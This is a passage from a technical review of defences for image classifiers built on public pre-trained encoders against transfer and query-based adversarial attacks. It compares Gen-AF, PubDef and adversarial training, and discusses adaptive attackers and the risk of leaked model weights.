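For AugReg and DINO, training on PAP alone gave almost perfect resistance to PAP but very little to DTA, even though both attacks come from the same public model. A developer who knows which public model the attacker has can therefore still be vulnerable after training against a weak attack on it. Training on DTA protected against both attacks, but clean accuracy was 7 to 9 points lower than with training on PAP.

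The MAE model is an exception, probably because both attacks exploit its first few layers, so resistance to one carries over to the other. Zheng and colleagues tested only the two attacks they also used in training, so a third attack that exploits other layers could still succeed.

### Adapting adversarial training to a pre-trained model

*Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* begins with a survey of existing defences. The researchers attacked traffic-sign classifiers with PAP and AdvEncoder, which trains a generator to make a universal perturbation. Here the attack success rate is the share of altered pictures that get a different label from the clean picture.

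| Defence | Attack success | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Altering the input with one of 19 effects, such as blur or compression, at full strength | Above 40% for AdvEncoder, and above 55% for PAP except with Gaussian blur | Large at full strength; fog and snow cost over 50% of accuracy even at the mildest setting |
| Pruning (removing weights) | Only slightly lower after removing 60% of the weights | Nearly 30% of accuracy by then |
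| Distilling the encoder on the new task's data | Above 50% on average | Noticeably lower accuracy |
| Adversarial training of the linear layer only | Above 50% on average | Noticeably lower accuracy |

The last row is unsurprising because the attacker still controls the features that the frozen encoder passes to the linear layer. Adversarial training can make that layer rely less on the features the attack changes most, but it can't restore information the attack has destroyed.

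The distillation result is some evidence against Renofeation, which also trains a network to imitate the public one. But the result is for ordinary distillation, without the dropout and weight averaging that gave Renofeation much of its protection on some tasks.

Adversarial training of the whole model has to change the encoder enough to make it robust, but a large change can ruin the features that made it worth reusing. The paper's own method, Gen-AF, has two stages intended to avoid this.

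In the first stage, Gen-AF trains on altered pictures with a very low learning rate for the encoder (0.0001) and a higher one for the new classifier (0.005). It also penalises changes in how pictures relate to one another:

Σᵢⱼ [ wᵢⱼ log(wᵢⱼ / vᵢⱼ) + (1 − wᵢⱼ) log((1 − wᵢⱼ) / (1 − vᵢⱼ)) ]

Here wᵢⱼ measures how far apart the features of clean pictures i and j are, relative to other pairs, and vᵢⱼ measures the same for the altered versions. The penalty is zero when the relative distances match. It allows features to shift as long as similar pictures stay close and different ones stay apart.

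Gen-AF's second stage recovers accuracy on clean pictures. It perturbs the weights of one layer at a time and measures how much the loss on altered pictures rises. It then freezes the layers that matter most for robustness and trains the least important 20% on clean pictures.

Gen-AF's published algorithm uses PGD to make the altered pictures once, before training begins, using the pre-trained encoder and the initial classifier, instead of recomputing them as the model changes. Like PubDef, Gen-AF therefore trains on attacks computed largely on a public model. Making the pictures only once probably explains much of its speed. One pass through the data took 20.90 seconds, compared with 60.88 seconds for adversarial fine-tuning with TRADES, a method that penalises differences between a model's answers to clean and altered pictures.

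The main comparison used encoders pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on STL-10. It covered two encoders, SimCLR and MoCo v2+, and also included PGD adversarial training and MART, which gives extra attention to pictures the model misclassifies. The columns for accuracy under attack give the lowest result from five universal attacks:

| Training | SimCLR, clean | SimCLR, under attack | MoCo v2+, clean | MoCo v2+, under attack |
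| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD adversarial training | 22.19% | 19.04% | 13.72% | 12.15% |
| MART | 42.79% | 42.24% | 42.79% | 41.28% |
| TRADES | 50.79% | 50.40% | 50.50% | 52.28% |
| Gen-AF | 68.69% | 62.28% | 69.09% | 59.41% |

Gen-AF is the most accurate in every column, but TRADES loses less accuracy under attack. For SimCLR, the strongest attack lowered accuracy by 0.39 points with TRADES and 6.41 points with Gen-AF. For MoCo v2+, Gen-AF lost nearly ten points, while TRADES was slightly more accurate on attacked pictures than on clean ones. So TRADES protected against attacks built on the public model. It fell behind Gen-AF because it reduced accuracy on clean pictures below the 62.81% (SimCLR) and 64.98% (MoCo v2+) that standard training reached.

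Better settings might have reduced that damage. PGD training reached only 13.72% clean accuracy on a task where random guessing gives about 10%, which suggests that training had broken down. In a separate test of Gen-AF's first stage, on a SimCLR encoder pre-trained on CIFAR-10, raising the encoder's learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.01 cut clean accuracy from 77.84% to 24.51%. If the other methods were trained with too high a learning rate for the encoder, lowering it would close part of Gen-AF's lead.

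Gen-AF's results also vary a lot across the 600 combinations of encoder, dataset and attack. One encoder pre-trained on CIFAR-10 and adapted to 20 ImageNet classes had 84.40% accuracy on clean images but 14.20% under PAP. Another encoder's accuracy on the same task fell from 85.00% to 36.41%. A developer would need to test the encoder they plan to use.

Developers who start from a robust public model don't have to make an ordinary encoder robust with a small dataset. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer that had been adversarially trained on ImageNet with a budget of 8/255. Under three attacks computed on the public version, error rates stayed well below 30% after full fine-tuning and below 45% with LoRA. DTA's error rates on models built from ordinary transformers were far higher. LoRA's error rate was almost ten points higher than that of full fine-tuning, although clean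 accuracy was similar, so developers who start from a robust model may still benefit from updating all the weights.

These models had no further adversarial training on the new task. Zhao and Bagchi's 2025 models did have this training, and they kept some of their accuracy even under white-box attacks.

### What happens when the attacker adapts?

Some defences fail once the attacker accounts for them. Wang and colleagues tried deleting random pixels from each submitted picture, classifying three versions made this way and taking a majority vote. When they deleted about 40% of the pixels, the success rate of targeted attacks on faces fell to 30.3%, but clean accuracy also fell, to 91.4%, and untargeted attacks still succeeded 92.47% of the time. They point out that an attacker can make the alteration more likely to survive this defence by deleting random pixels while computing it.

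Wang and colleagues saw no clear way round their neuron-distance defence, because an attacker without the developer's training pictures can't reproduce the retrained model. This is reasonable, but the attacker may not need an exact copy. Someone who collected other photographs of the same people could follow the published retraining method and use the result as a surrogate. But retraining might push the surrogate's features in a different direction from those of the developer's model, and then the attack would gain little. Wang and colleagues didn't test this.

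Wang and colleagues also suggest building several models from different public ones and combining their predictions by vote. An attacker could respond by adding up the losses for all the public models and looking for one alteration that works on every model. Wang and colleagues cite a white-box attack that beat an ensemble this way, but they leave open whether it would work in transfer learning.

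Sitawarin and colleagues tested PubDef against a similar attack, which combined four public models, one from each group, into a single surrogate. They built three combinations and used all 11 attack methods on each. On CIFAR-10, PubDef kept 91.7% accuracy against the best of these attacks, compared with 88.6% against the best attack from a single model. Combining public models therefore didn't help this attacker, although Sitawarin and colleagues left more sophisticated combinations for later work.

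An attacker who can train a new surrogate is a more serious threat. Sitawarin and colleagues accept that a well-funded attacker could collect pictures, pay people to label them or use the target's own labels, and train a private model that was not used in PubDef's training. Using the target's labels is a form of distillation, because it trains the new model to copy the target's answers. Arakelyan and colleagues found that fine-tuned surrogates rarely beat an attack on the backbone alone, but their targets had no defence. A copy of the target could be far more useful against PubDef, which trains the target to resist attacks from public models but not from models like itself.

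PubDef's success against unfamiliar attacks supports this concern. Sitawarin and colleagues compared the directions in which different attacks altered the same pictures. The average cosine was about 0.23 for attacks from two adversarially trained models of the same kind, whereas unrelated directions in a picture with thousands of pixel values would give a cosine close to zero. PubDef may generalise well because attacks from public models resemble one another. If so, a private surrogate that produces different alterations could defeat it.

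Secretly switching to another public model gives uneven protection. Lei and colleagues trained their 2026 attack on one public encoder and used it on classifiers built from nine encoders, including the original. Depending on which encoder the attack was trained on, an average of 61.22% to 82.71% of the altered pictures received the attacker's chosen label. The success rate was 3.61% for one pair of encoders and more than 99% for several others. These encoders were all small and similar, so attacks may transfer less well between more varied models. The study didn't test the attack against any defence.

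Attackers can also ignore the pixel limit and use an adversarial patch, which changes a small area of the picture by any amount. *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* tested patches made with AdvEncoder for traffic signs. Gen-AF classified more than 90% of the patched pictures correctly when combined with a step that alters the input first, such as blurring. But the attacker hadn't taken that step into account when designing the patches, so this wasn't an adaptive test.

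Queries expose a clear weakness in PubDef. Sitawarin and colleagues ran the query-based Square attack on CIFAR-10 classifiers. They then added an existing defence that uses random noise to make it harder for the attacker to tell which changes help. The noise in this table has a standard deviation of 0.02:

| Training | Noise | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after 100 queries | Accuracy after 1,000 queries |
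| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | No | 96.3% | 36.6% | 0.2% |
| Ordinary | Yes | 89.2% | 75.4% | 66.2% |
| Adversarial | No | 85.3% | 77.9% | 67.3% |
| Adversarial | Yes | 85.0% | 81.7% | 78.9% |
| PubDef | No | 96.1% | 55.2% | 8.8% |
| PubDef | Yes | 88.9% | 82.1% | 79.8% |

Without noise, a thousand queries reduced PubDef's accuracy to 8.8%, while adversarial training kept 67.3%. Adding noise put PubDef slightly ahead but lowered its accuracy on normal pictures by 7.2 points, so a developer who needs protection against both public models and queries loses most of PubDef's advantage on those pictures. An attacker could also cancel out the noise by sending the same picture many times and averaging the scores, but this would take more queries, which the service might notice or block.

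### Can a developer rely on hidden weights?

When Sitawarin and colleagues tested PubDef against a white-box attacker, who has the model's weights, PGD with enough steps reduced its accuracy to 0%. They expected this, since the network never trained against attacks on itself. Gen-AF may have the same weakness, because its altered pictures come from the model as it was before training. Its main experiments use only attacks built on public encoders, so they don't measure how well it resists a white-box attacker.

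Critics of such defences can cite the principle Auguste Kerckhoffs set out for military ciphers in 1883, that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. By this standard, a classifier that is safe only while its weights are secret is fragile. Employees or intruders can copy the weights, and the developer may never find out. In white-box testing, the attacker already has the weights, so nobody has to guess how likely a leak is.

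Defenders of secrecy can reply that the weights serve as the secret key, since PubDef's method is public and only the weights are hidden. Sitawarin and colleagues argue that white-box research assumes attackers have powers that are hard to obtain in practice, and that defending against such attackers lowers accuracy on normal pictures. They would keep the weights on a server, return only the top label, limit the number of queries and watch for suspicious use. These measures can't stop attacks from a public model, which need neither the weights nor repeated queries, so PubDef would handle those.

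A classifier's weights are harder to keep secret than a cryptographic key. A good cipher reveals almost nothing useful about its key however often people use it, but a classifier's answers reveal something about its weights, which is why query attacks and distillation work. Leaked weights are also harder to replace than a key, because the developer has to train a new model, and attackers could use the leaked one as a surrogate for attacking it. With PubDef, the developer could add the leaked model to the list of sources and train against it, though nobody knows how well that would work against an adaptive attacker.

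A model also can't be kept secret if it runs on a customer's phone or in a car, because the customer has the file. Sitawarin and colleagues say that PubDef is unsuitable for such products, and cite a 2016 study that reverse-engineered Google's filter for phishing pages.

For a model on a server, the reported accuracies give a rough estimate of how much leakage PubDef can tolerate. Suppose a share r of attacks come from people who have the weights. PubDef gets all of those wrong, so its accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 is 88.6% × (1 − r). The adversarially trained model is at most 68.8% accurate, because a white-box attacker could always submit the same transfer attacks. PubDef is more accurate as long as r is below about 22%. The same calculation gives 35% for CIFAR-100 and 43% for ImageNet. The true thresholds are probably higher, since white-box attacks would also lower the adversarially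 trained model's accuracy.

But r is unlikely to stay constant. It may be zero for years and then rise quickly if somebody publishes the weights. A photo-sorting service could accept that risk and retrain after a leak. If a system controls access to bank accounts, attackers might do the damage before anyone noticed, and adversarial training would at least give them a defence to overcome.
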